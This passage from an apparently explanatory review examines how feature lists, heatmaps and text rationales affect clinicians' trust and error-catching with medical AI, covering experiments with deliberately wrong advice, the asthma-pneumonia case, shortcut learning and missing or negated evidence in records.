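Free-text rationales were the most popular, with 15 first-place rankings, followed by LIME with 12. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first. Eighteen participants said the rationales increased their confidence, compared with 12 for LIME. The similar patients were the least popular choice for real clinical use, although more participants said they increased trust than said the same of either kind of highlighting.

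The two methods that did best on trust were also the least connected to the model's calculations. GPT-4 worked from the note and the prediction, so it could write a convincing case without any information about how the model had reached its output. The search for similar patients considered only those with the outcome the model had predicted. If the model predicted death, the search would therefore always return three patients who had died, whether or not the prediction was right.

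When Hou and Wang sorted the comments into themes, they counted an explanation as "accurate" if it aligned with clinicians' expectations and thought processes. By this definition, 15 participants found the rationales accurate. This measures plausibility but does not show that the rationales were faithful.

The survey shows even less about catching errors. Before it began, Hou and Wang reviewed the examples to make sure they contained no obviously incorrect or irrelevant information. This was reasonable for comparing formats, but it removed the cases that a clinician's check is supposed to catch. In terms of the table above, the survey gives some idea of how often screened explanations look sensible, but not of how often faulty ones do. The participants also never had to decide whether to act on a prediction.

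Developers sometimes use the same kind of approval to check a new model. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution found that the features SHAP ranked highly matched their clinical experience. The researchers warn that this agreement is not evidence of clinical benefit.

### Antidepressants: right and wrong advice

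To test whether clinicians can use explanations to catch errors, an experiment has to include wrong advice and measure whether the final decisions are right. Agreement with the model doesn't measure this, because a clinician who accepts all of its advice agrees every time and is exactly as accurate as the model. If an explanation makes people agree more, their decisions will improve when the advice is right and get worse when it is wrong.

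*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment, run in 2019 with 220 clinicians who prescribed antidepressants, nearly nine in ten of them in psychiatry. Each clinician chose a drug for 17 invented patients, five without a recommendation and twelve with one. A third of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers could control which ones because they had made them up. For example, a wrong recommendation might be venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, a condition that makes the drug a poor choice.

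Some recommendations had no explanation. Some came with a feature list of four aspects of the patient's medical history, and some with relevant prescribing rules, such as a preference for sedating drugs in patients with insomnia. A fourth group came with a placebo, a sentence stating only that the recommendations used the patient's diagnosis codes. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Without any recommendation, the clinicians averaged 0.357. With recommendations, their scores were as follows.

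| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when given wrong advice with a feature list than when given no advice, so the list did not protect them from the error. The evidence that the list made the wrong advice more harmful is weaker, because clinicians scored only slightly lower with the list than with the advice alone, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

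One reason may be that the list contained little for them to catch. Its items came from the patient's history, and a clinician could confirm them. The mistake was in the step from this history to the drug, which the list did not show. The prescribing rules came closer to showing that step, and the score with wrong advice was highest with them, though again the differences between explanations were small and uncertain.

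The clinicians did not follow the advice very often, although two-thirds of it was right. They would have scored 0.667 by always choosing the recommended drug, but they scored 0.356 with recommendations, practically the same as without. Those who described themselves as not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent among the "extremely familiar". The more familiar clinicians were also more confident but slightly less accurate, so their lower agreement with the advice did not reflect better judgement. Familiarity was self-rated, so this is weak evidence about the effect of real knowledge of machine learning.

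### Chest radiographs

In 2022, a team of computer scientists and radiologists tested two kinds of explanation on another 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest radiographs with the help of a simulated assistant, which gave the right diagnosis for six and a wrong one for two. Alongside the advice, some physicians saw boxes drawn around the parts of the image said to support the diagnosis, the visual equivalent of a feature list. Others saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds, so the explanations were probably better than those of many real systems.

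When the advice was right, physicians' diagnoses were correct 92.8 percent of the time with boxes and 85.3 percent with comparison images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct only 23.6 percent of the time with boxes and 26.1 percent with comparison images, a difference small enough to be chance. Few trials included wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

The boxes also made physicians quicker to agree with the assistant, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. The physicians' ratings of the advice and their confidence in their diagnoses did not differ detectably between the two explanations, so asking them which one had influenced them more would not have revealed the effect. The results show that boxes were better than comparison images when the advice was right, but not whether boxes were better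 than no explanation, because every group received one.

Other work on images did include that comparison, and its results favour explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest radiographs. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps, which colour the influential areas of an image, than with the model's output alone. The maps also helped them to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A radiologist can check a coloured area directly for a lesion. A clinician cannot use a feature list to check a prediction about the next 24 hours in the same way, because the patient may not deteriorate even if every item is true.

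Results from other studies are less clear. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of genetic syndromes, wrong predictions lowered participants' confidence slightly more when an explanation was present, but the uncertainty was large. Rosenbacke's review includes a study in which 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a trial with 457 clinicians in which explanations also did not help them recognize a biased model.

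By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance, meaning how often they accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Such a combined score can rise even when clinicians follow more of the wrong advice. Suppose that 75 percent of the advice is right, and that an explanation raises acceptance of right advice from 70 to 85 percent and acceptance of wrong advice from 50 to 60 percent. The overall score then rises from 65 to about 74 percent.

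### Doses in intensive care

In intensive care there is often no agreed right answer, so researchers can measure only how much advice changes a decision. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Recommendations from an AI system shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from the dose prescribed without advice. Adding a feature list made no substantial difference, with a shift of 85 ml an hour, and doctors who rated the list as useful were no more likely to follow the advice.

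Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. They may have noticed a fault, or the model may have found a real pattern that doctors do not usually see. The experiment cannot show which, because it had no correct dose for comparison.

The same group later ran a more realistic test with deliberately dangerous advice (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). In a mock ward, 38 physicians examined mannequins, read the charts and chose doses before seeing a recommendation. Each physician saw six patients, and for two of them the recommended dose was far too high or too low. The physicians then saw the advice with four explanations, one of which listed the five most important features, and said whether they would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

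They stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. If one in ten recommendations were unsafe, as in the invented example above, about a quarter of the doses they stopped would be unsafe. Fewer than 3 percent of the doses they allowed through would be unsafe, compared with 7 percent in the example. However, the unsafe doses were extreme, and subtler errors would be harder to catch.

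The explanations may have had little to do with this success. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the eye movements of 19 physicians in the simulation. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the sample was too small to show whether that difference was real.

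The physicians had already chosen their own doses, so they could recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own. This also checks the model against medical knowledge, but it applies to the model's output and doesn't require a list. Risk scores are harder to check this way, because few clinicians have their own number in mind when a screen shows that a patient's risk is 47 percent.

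### When the list itself is wrong

He and colleagues tested their insulin explanations on eight clinicians and 40 cases. The clinicians first chose doses unaided, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. Their average error, measured against a specialist panel's doses, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Their confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 to 7.8 and then 8.5. All the clinicians completed the stages in the same order, at least a week apart, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases again.

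In ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanations with faulty ones without the clinicians' knowledge. They shuffled the features and their scores but left the recommended doses unchanged, and experts confirmed that none of the resulting items was medically plausible. The benefit of the explanations, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, particularly for junior doctors.

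The clinicians evidently paid attention to the explanations, but the experiment does not show how the faulty ones led to worse doses. Some clinicians may have believed the false reasons and adjusted the dose to fit them. Others may have correctly noticed that the list made no sense, but then chosen a worse dose because they rejected a good recommendation along with it.

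## When the model relies on evidence the clinician did not expect

Suppose a physician sees the entry "asthma: lowers risk" from the earlier pneumonia example and finds in the chart that the patient has asthma. The entry looks like unexpected evidence, a feature that the model uses but the clinician would have left out or counted the other way.

### What could have put the item there

The model may have learned an effect of treatment, such as the more aggressive care for patients with asthma in that example. It may also have learned a shortcut from the way staff write records. For example, if doctors noted a history of asthma mainly for patients well enough to talk about their past, the entry would be a sign that a patient was less sick.

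Asthma could also stand in for something the record does not contain. In a lecture on the case, Caruana (2017) pointed out that people with asthma often seek care sooner, so the entry may indicate that the patient arrived early in the illness. Or the association may be real but new to the physician, as it would be if an asthma drug also protected against pneumonia. It's also possible that the model does not use asthma this way, and that the explanation method attributed the effect of a correlated feature, such as wheezing, to asthma.

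The list has the same entry in all five cases, so telling them apart requires information from outside it. The table gives the results one would usually expect from three tests.

| Cause of the entry | Delete asthma and predict again | Look for the pattern at another hospital | Apply a second explanation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of treatment | Risk rises | Present if care is similar | Entry stays |
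| Recording habit | Risk rises | Weaker if staff record histories differently | Entry stays |
| Stand-in for early arrival | Risk rises | Present if asthma patients come early there too | Entry stays |
| Real protective association | Risk rises | Present | Entry stays |
| Artefact of the method | Little change | Says nothing about the method | Entry often disappears |

Deleting the item is the easiest test. It requires a copy of the model that accepts edited records and someone who can run it, but no other patients' data and hardly any statistics. The test mainly distinguishes an artefact from the other causes, and it can fail to do so. For example, if asthma is deleted but the note also mentions an asthma inhaler, the model may get the same information from the inhaler, and the prediction will barely change even though the model does rely on asthma.

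Checking the evidence with a second explanation method requires the same access and some knowledge of what each method measures. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree without either being wrong, so evidence missing from one explanation does not prove an error. Agreement between methods does not rule one out, since SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial cases and may go wrong in the same way.

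Checking whether the pattern holds at another hospital takes much more work. It requires a data-sharing agreement, records that code asthma in the same way, and an analyst who can allow for differences between the two groups of patients. It is a good way to expose a local recording habit. But it can be falsely reassuring if the pattern is caused by treatment, because the other hospital probably also treats these patients aggressively and so could show the same pattern.

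Another option is to look at asthma's effect across all patients, which requires either a model whose workings are open or thousands of records to run the model on. This shows whether asthma lowers the predicted risk for everyone or only in combination with certain other factors, and whether the effect comes from only a few cases. It doesn't show why patients with asthma do better. To find out why, someone has to know how hospitals treat them, or compare those who received intensive care with those who didn't. That comparison is difficult because doctors choose sicker patients for intensive care. A patient's physician may know how the hospital treats such patients, but usually has neither the data nor the model access that the other tests require.

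*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives a real example of a stand-in. Deasy and colleagues built a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care records, without first selecting the variables, and a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. Presumably families and staff call a priest when they already believe the patient is dying. The model uses the visit, so deleting it should change the prediction, and other hospitals might well have the same pattern. But the predictions would go wrong if visiting customs changed.

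### Asthma and pneumonia

The asthma entry comes from a real project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

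Another system in the project was less accurate but learned rules that people could read, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after thinking it over they said the pattern in the data was probably real. Patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which accounted for their lower death rate.

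Anyone could see that the rule was odd, but to explain it, the doctors needed to know where hospitals send patients with asthma rather than what asthma does to the lungs. Their explanation also showed why the rule was dangerous. A model that used it to decide on admissions could have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because hospitals admitted them. Caruana (2022) considers the same model good for a health insurer that wants to predict deaths under existing care. Whether an odd item is a fault therefore depends partly on how people will use the prediction, which a feature list does not show.

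The researchers decided against using the neural networks. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without that feature, but they had no way of finding out what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

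Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a model that adds up 56 terms on the log-odds scale. Each feature has its own curve, and the remaining terms are for pairs of features. The model's AUC was 0.858, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846. Each term can be drawn as a graph that applies to every patient, so a reader can go through the whole model without knowing in advance what to look for.

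The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, patterns not noticed in the earlier project. The researchers suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before removing either term. The graph for heart rate showed no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because staff had treated such rates as normal and entered them as zero.

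A feature list might never have revealed the asthma problem. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues explain predictions of hospital readmission by listing the six terms that most raise each patient's risk. Asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia, so such a list would have left it out. A list that also included terms that lower risk would have shown asthma only for patients who had it, and only if it ranked high enough.

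The open model also made the error easier to fix. The researchers could set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk, without changing the other terms. If they had removed the asthma feature and retrained the model, the terms for correlated features would have changed too, and some might have wrongly lowered the predicted risk in its place. But an expert would have to choose the size of a redrawn term, because most patients with asthma had gone to intensive care and the records held little about how they would have fared at home.

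A person can read every term in a model that has 56. For the readmission model, which had more than 4,000, Caruana and colleagues examined the predictions for three patients instead.

### Heatmaps of the wrong part of the chest

The doctors in the pneumonia project could discuss a rule at a meeting. In the 457-clinician trial mentioned earlier, published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians judging one patient at a time would notice that a model was relying on the wrong evidence. According to The Hospitalist, hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took a web survey between April 2022 and January 2023. They judged from the symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest radiograph whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing each patient's acute respiratory failure.

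Each clinician first assessed two patients without help, then six with predictions from a model and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from deliberately biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heatmaps of the parts of the radiograph that had influenced the model (226 people).

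One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Researchers had trained it to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Another model identified overweight patients as having heart failure, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, a co-author told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

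| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73% | – |
| Standard model | about 76% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | about 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | about 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | about 64% | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy far more than the standard ones raised it, and the heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven lost points. Healthcare Dive reports that this recovery was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. Most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant the faults to be obvious and expected participants to notice them.

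The trial doesn't show why they failed to. Some may have ignored the heatmaps, as some cancer-drug prescribers in Naiseh's interviews ignored explanations. Others may have seen the coloured vertebrae and thought the display was imprecise, or assumed the model could detect something there that they couldn't. Jabbour thought clinicians have to understand what kind of information a heatmap gives before they judge a particular one. The participants were also younger than average and had no real patient in front of them, and either could have affected the results.

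### Would a list have worked better?

An odd item may be easier to notice in a list of words than in a heatmap, because a reader can understand an entry such as "visit from a priest" directly but has to guess what a coloured patch over the spine stands for.

But putting the explanation into words can also hide what is odd about the model. For the model that predicted age, a faithful list would have included an entry such as "age 84: raises risk of pneumonia". Most physicians would have accepted it, because old age is a risk factor for pneumonia. Similarly, "high body mass index" would be a plausible reason to suspect heart failure. These models were flawed because they relied on age or weight and almost nothing else, and a ranking shows this only if readers can see how small the other scores are.

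Experiments on images also differ from one another. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent unaided, 87.7 percent with a model's predictions, and 88.5 percent when heatmaps were added. The gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias.

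The experiments with feature lists give little reason to expect much better results. The lists did not protect the antidepressant prescribers from wrong advice, and shuffled lists reduced the benefit of good insulin advice. But neither experiment is directly comparable to the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, because neither used a list that accurately showed a model's shortcut.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

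A reader who already suspects a particular shortcut is much better able to detect it than one who doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding shortcuts to the training data. In one task, a network estimated bone age from hand radiographs. The researchers added a hospital tag to the training images of all children who had not reached puberty, so the network could rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

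To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had put in other classes and reran the prediction. They called a network faulty if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the class linked to the shortcut, and sound if fewer than 10 percent did for any class. This is the deletion test in reverse, and it requires knowing what to add.

They then compared heatmaps on a similarity scale where 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate resemblance and 0.2 to 0.4 means weak. When the image contained the tag, Integrated Gradients did fairly well on the faulty network, with heatmaps that scored 0.67 for similarity to an ideal one highlighting only the tag. All the methods did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

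For images without the tag, the researchers concluded that the heatmaps did not reveal the fault. The Integrated Gradients results are less clear, because the faulty and sound networks' heatmaps had a similarity of only 0.35. But a hospital has only one network, with no sound version for comparison, and two separately trained networks may produce different heatmaps for harmless reasons. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

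Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave faulty classifiers a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when people had been warned and also saw scores for named concepts, one of which was the shortcut.

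These participants were not clinicians, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the results extend to other data, such as time series. They cite a similar study of text by Bastings and colleagues, in which success depended on the method, the task and the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in clinical notes

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, found that language models treat drinking as a sign of current or past drug use when they read the social history in patients' notes. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, wrongly reported drug use in 66 percent of notes that recorded drinking but no drug use, compared with 29 percent of notes that recorded neither. Smoking had a similar effect.

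The researchers then deleted the mentions of alcohol and ran the model again. False reports fell from 66 to 55 percent, so the mentions did influence the answers. But this 11-point drop is less than a third of the 37-point gap between the two groups of notes. Something else in the notes of people who drink must also have mattered, or the deletions left traces. A list of predictive phrases headed by "drinks alcohol" would have been accurate for many of these errors, but incomplete.

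Many clinicians would also have accepted such a phrase. Sakib and colleagues note that the errors resemble documented biases among health professionals, and a reader who has the same bias will not find the phrase odd. In notes that recorded drinking, the error rate was 71 percent for men and 54 percent for women. A single patient's list can't reveal this gap because seeing it requires comparing many patients.

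Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, tested how a patient's gender affects the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. They used it to check hospital discharge summaries for 16 diseases for which gender makes no difference to the diagnosis. When they changed one word indicating gender and kept the clinical evidence the same, the model's answer changed in 9.7 to 53.5 percent of cases, depending on the disease. It changed most often for high blood pressure.

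Both studies used models that extract facts from notes rather than predict future events, and larger or newer models may behave differently. The studies still show that it is easy to test whether a suspected word influences a model. It is harder to know which word to suspect, because the features that influence a model are rarely known in advance, according to the 2026 paper.

Researchers are trying to automate the search. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training texts without their labels and propose recurring patterns that should not matter to the task. Each comes with code that checks whether a text has the pattern, and a later step edits texts to test whether the pattern affects the classifier. This method requires the training data, the classifier and someone who can run the software. As Adebayo and colleagues point out, it also requires an expert in the subject to decide whether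 a pattern is irrelevant.

The method in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* corrects some answers without identifying the shortcut. It tracks how the model's preference for "yes" or "no" develops through its layers, and uses this to decide whether to strengthen the preference, oppose it or leave the answer alone. For high blood pressure, the share of answers that changed with gender fell from 53.5 to 38.0 percent. More than a third of the answers still depended on an irrelevant word, and a clinician would still not know which word it was.

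### Rejecting a signal that is right

An unfamiliar item can also be correct. In the readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, a few recent outpatient visits raised a patient's risk of returning to hospital, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lowered it. Many of the patients with that many visits came in once or twice a week for dialysis, so they were already receiving regular care outside the hospital ward. A physician who saw "150 outpatient visits: lowers risk" without knowing this might reasonably think the model had the direction wrong.

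In another example, from the pneumonia model, the combined term for age and cancer added the most risk for the youngest cancer patients and less for older ones, although risk otherwise rises with age. The researchers thought this probably reflected the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Someone who removed every term that ran against the usual trend would have removed this one too.

There is less direct evidence about how often clinicians make this mistake. We cannot determine this from the earlier experiment in which intensive-care doctors found some listed variables implausible. In the dog-breed study, warning people about shortcuts lowered the median rating of sound classifiers from 4 to 3 when they saw only predictions or saw scores for named concepts. The median did not change with the other two kinds of explanation. So a warning may make people more suspicious of good models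 too, though clinicians might react differently when judging patients.

Explanation methods can make a model appear to use a shortcut it has not learned. Adebayo and colleagues gave tagged radiographs to networks that did not use the tag, and the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients still had a similarity of 0.46 to one that highlighted only the tag. A reader would have had some reason to think the networks relied on it.

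When most predictions are sound, false alarms can outweigh the errors caught, as with odd lists. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner saw this with automatic corrections. When they asked their model to reason step by step before answering, it corrected 35.7 percent of its errors but spoiled 47.5 percent of its correct answers, a net loss of 6,206 correct answers. In the 2025 study of drug use, the same instruction was the most effective remedy for Llama-3.1-70B, cutting false reports from 66 to 34 percent in notes that recorded drinking. A remedy for one shortcut may therefore do harm in another task or model.

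The harm from a wrong judgement also depends on whether the item raises or lowers the predicted risk. If a priest's visit raises the risk and the physician takes it seriously, the patient gets an extra examination that may prove unnecessary. But a physician who believes that asthma lowers the risk may send home a patient who needs intensive care. An unexplained item that lowers the risk therefore needs stronger support before anyone acts on it, yet many displays show only the items that raise it.

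## When the deciding evidence is absent

A clinician can question an odd entry on a feature list, but a list can also look sensible and still leave out the main reason for the score. This can happen when the prediction depends on evidence that is missing from the record, the model's input or the displayed list. The table gives an invented example of each of four kinds of missing evidence.

| What is missing | What the clinician sees | Wrong conclusion it invites |
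|---|---|---|
| A symptom the patient does not have (the note reads "no fever") | A list of words that includes "fever" | The patient's fever raised the risk |
| A test that nobody ordered, when the model uses the lack of an order | A low risk, with only risk-raising findings listed | The model has checked for heart trouble and found none |
| A fact that never reached the model, such as chest pain the patient mentioned at the bedside | A list without chest pain | The model took the chest pain into account, and it made little difference |
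| A feature just below the list's cut-off, such as poor kidney function | A list without kidney function | Kidney function had no effect |

The last two displays look alike, although the chest pain could not have affected the prediction and the kidney function did.

### A troponin test nobody ordered

Take an invented model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. Its log-odds start at −2. The patient is over 65 and has high blood pressure, which add 0.5 and 0.3. Nobody has ordered a troponin test, and the model subtracts 1.1 for that, because in its training data doctors mostly ordered the test when they suspected a heart attack:

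log-odds = −2 + 0.5 + 0.3 − 1.1 = −2.3

The risk is 9 percent, but it would be 23 percent without the last term. A list of the findings present includes only age and blood pressure, which both raise the risk, so it doesn't explain why the risk is low. Someone with neither finding and a normal troponin result would have a higher risk, 12 percent.

The 9 percent estimate is low largely because the physician and their colleagues did not order a troponin test, so it partly reflects their own judgment that the patient's heart is fine. The physician may mistake it for an independent second opinion. If they simply forgot to order the test, the low estimate will falsely reassure them.

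Whether an attribution score shows any of this depends on the reference patient. If the reference patient also had no test, the missing test scores zero, because the two patients do not differ on it. If the reference patient had a normal result, which adds nothing to the log-odds, the missing test scores −1.1 and has the largest effect of the three. If the reference is an average over the training patients, the score falls in between. For example, if 80 percent of them had no test, the average contribution is −0.88 and this patient's score is −1.1 + 0.88 = −0.22, small enough that a short list of features could leave it out.

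The estimate is also wrong if the physician now orders the test. A normal result removes the −1.1, which raises the estimated risk from 9 to 23 percent, and an elevated result would presumably raise it further. The possible results of a test cannot all be evidence of higher risk, because if one raises the estimate, another must lower it. The model learned from tests that doctors ordered because they suspected a problem, so it will overestimate the risk of someone tested only as a precaution.

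### Laboratory orders as predictors of survival

The best-known measurement of how much orders reveal comes from Agniel, Kohane and Weber's *Biases in electronic health record data* (BMJ, 2018). They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. They examined how well each of 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that period, according to the hospitals' records.

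The first experiment left out the test results and used only age, sex, race and whether the patient had had the test. Whether a test was ordered was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86 percent). For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die. Blood gas tests, which doctors use for patients with serious breathing or circulation problems, had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which the hospitals typically ordered at routine checkups. A missing order can thus indicate a lower or higher risk of death, depending on the test.

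The second experiment compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and, for patients with an earlier test of the same kind, the time since that test. With pairs of tests, either the result or the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race for 174 kinds of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68 percent). For example, 85.4 percent of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 93.0 percent of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4 percent of those with a high count at that hour. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test indicated how worried the doctors were. A clinician could not learn this from a list with the entry "white cell count: normal".

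For the two troponin tests in the study, the result predicted survival better than the timing did, and combining result and timing predicted it best. That seems right for a test that detects heart damage directly, but a model cannot use the result when there is none.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one kind of test at a time. A model with dozens of features might gain less from timing, because other features would contain some of the same information. For instance, inpatient status explained part of the effect of the hour. The records are also about twenty years old, and three-year survival is a different outcome from deterioration within a day. Still, sicker patients have more data in other records too. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia and found that severely ill patients had about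 five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones.

Hospitals differ in when they order tests, so a model that relies on tests not being ordered may also fail at another hospital. Its feature lists could look exactly the same there.

### Words that are not in the note

Highlighting cannot mark a word that the note does not contain. The methods behind it have the same limit, because LIME can delete only words that are in the note and attention gives weight only to those words.

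A table of features can show the effect of an absent finding, because every feature has a row whether or not the patient has the finding. Suppose a linear model gives the word "intubated" a coefficient of 2, and the word appears in 10 percent of notes. For a note without it, coefficient × (value − mean) gives 2 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.2. Every word missing from the note has a score like this, and most of the model's vocabulary is missing, so a display would have to select a few.

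Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in image classifiers in *What is Missing?*. A network may identify an Irish setter partly because the photograph shows no features of a spaniel. A heatmap of that photograph can highlight the setter's snout and feet, but it can't highlight a spaniel's snout that isn't there. The researchers therefore computed attribution scores for "Irish setter" on photographs of other dogs, where a spaniel's snout can appear and get a negative score.

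For clinical notes, the equivalent would be to compute scores for the same outcome on other patients' notes. If "chest pain" raises the predicted risk in those notes, its absence from this one probably helped keep the predicted risk low. This is only an analogy, since Hesse and colleagues worked with images. To run the test, a single patient's physician would also need access to the model and a collection of notes.

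### "No fever"

Negated findings do appear in the note, but word-level methods split them up. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the log-odds for "fever" alone, subtracts 0.4 for "no fever", and adds nothing for "no" alone. Averaging over the two possible orders gives these Shapley values:

- "Fever" contributes 0.8 if it comes first and −0.4 if it comes second, so its score is 0.2.
- "No" contributes 0 if it comes first and −1.2 if it comes second, so its score is −0.6.

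The scores add up to −0.4, as they should. But the display marks "fever" as raising the risk of a patient who does not have one. If the software also hides short, common words to reduce clutter, the clinician sees only "fever".

A cruder model that ignores "no" and counts every mention of fever as a fever would produce the same highlight. The highlight would then accurately reflect a serious fault. Someone with access to the model can tell which of the two it is by deleting "no" and running it again. The first model's log-odds rise by 1.2, and the cruder model's do not change.

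Some medical models do seem to respond weakly to negation. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examined CheXagent, a model that matches chest radiographs to text, using a prompt stating that there was no fluid around the lungs. The negation word had a relative attribution score of only 0.107, which the researchers took as a sign of poor sensitivity. Retraining on statements with opposite meanings raised the score to 0.127. The deletion test would be stronger evidence, because a single word's score depends on how the attribution method divides credit among the words.

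Searching for "no" and "not" would also miss many negations. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) lists "resolved", "removed" and "rule out" as forms of negation in medical reports. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) gives the abbreviation NAD, for "nothing abnormal discovered", which negates all abnormal findings without naming any.

Developers can avoid splitting the phrase by treating a finding and its status as one feature. *Negation Detection for Clinical Text Mining in Russian* (2020) describes classifiers that sort patient histories by whether they record a disease, deny it or don't mention it. A list built on these labels could show "heart attack: denied" as a single entry. It would also distinguish findings that were denied from those that weren't mentioned. This matters because a doctor who writes "no chest pain" has probably asked about it, while a note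 that doesn't mention chest pain may mean nobody asked.

### Filled-in values that look measured

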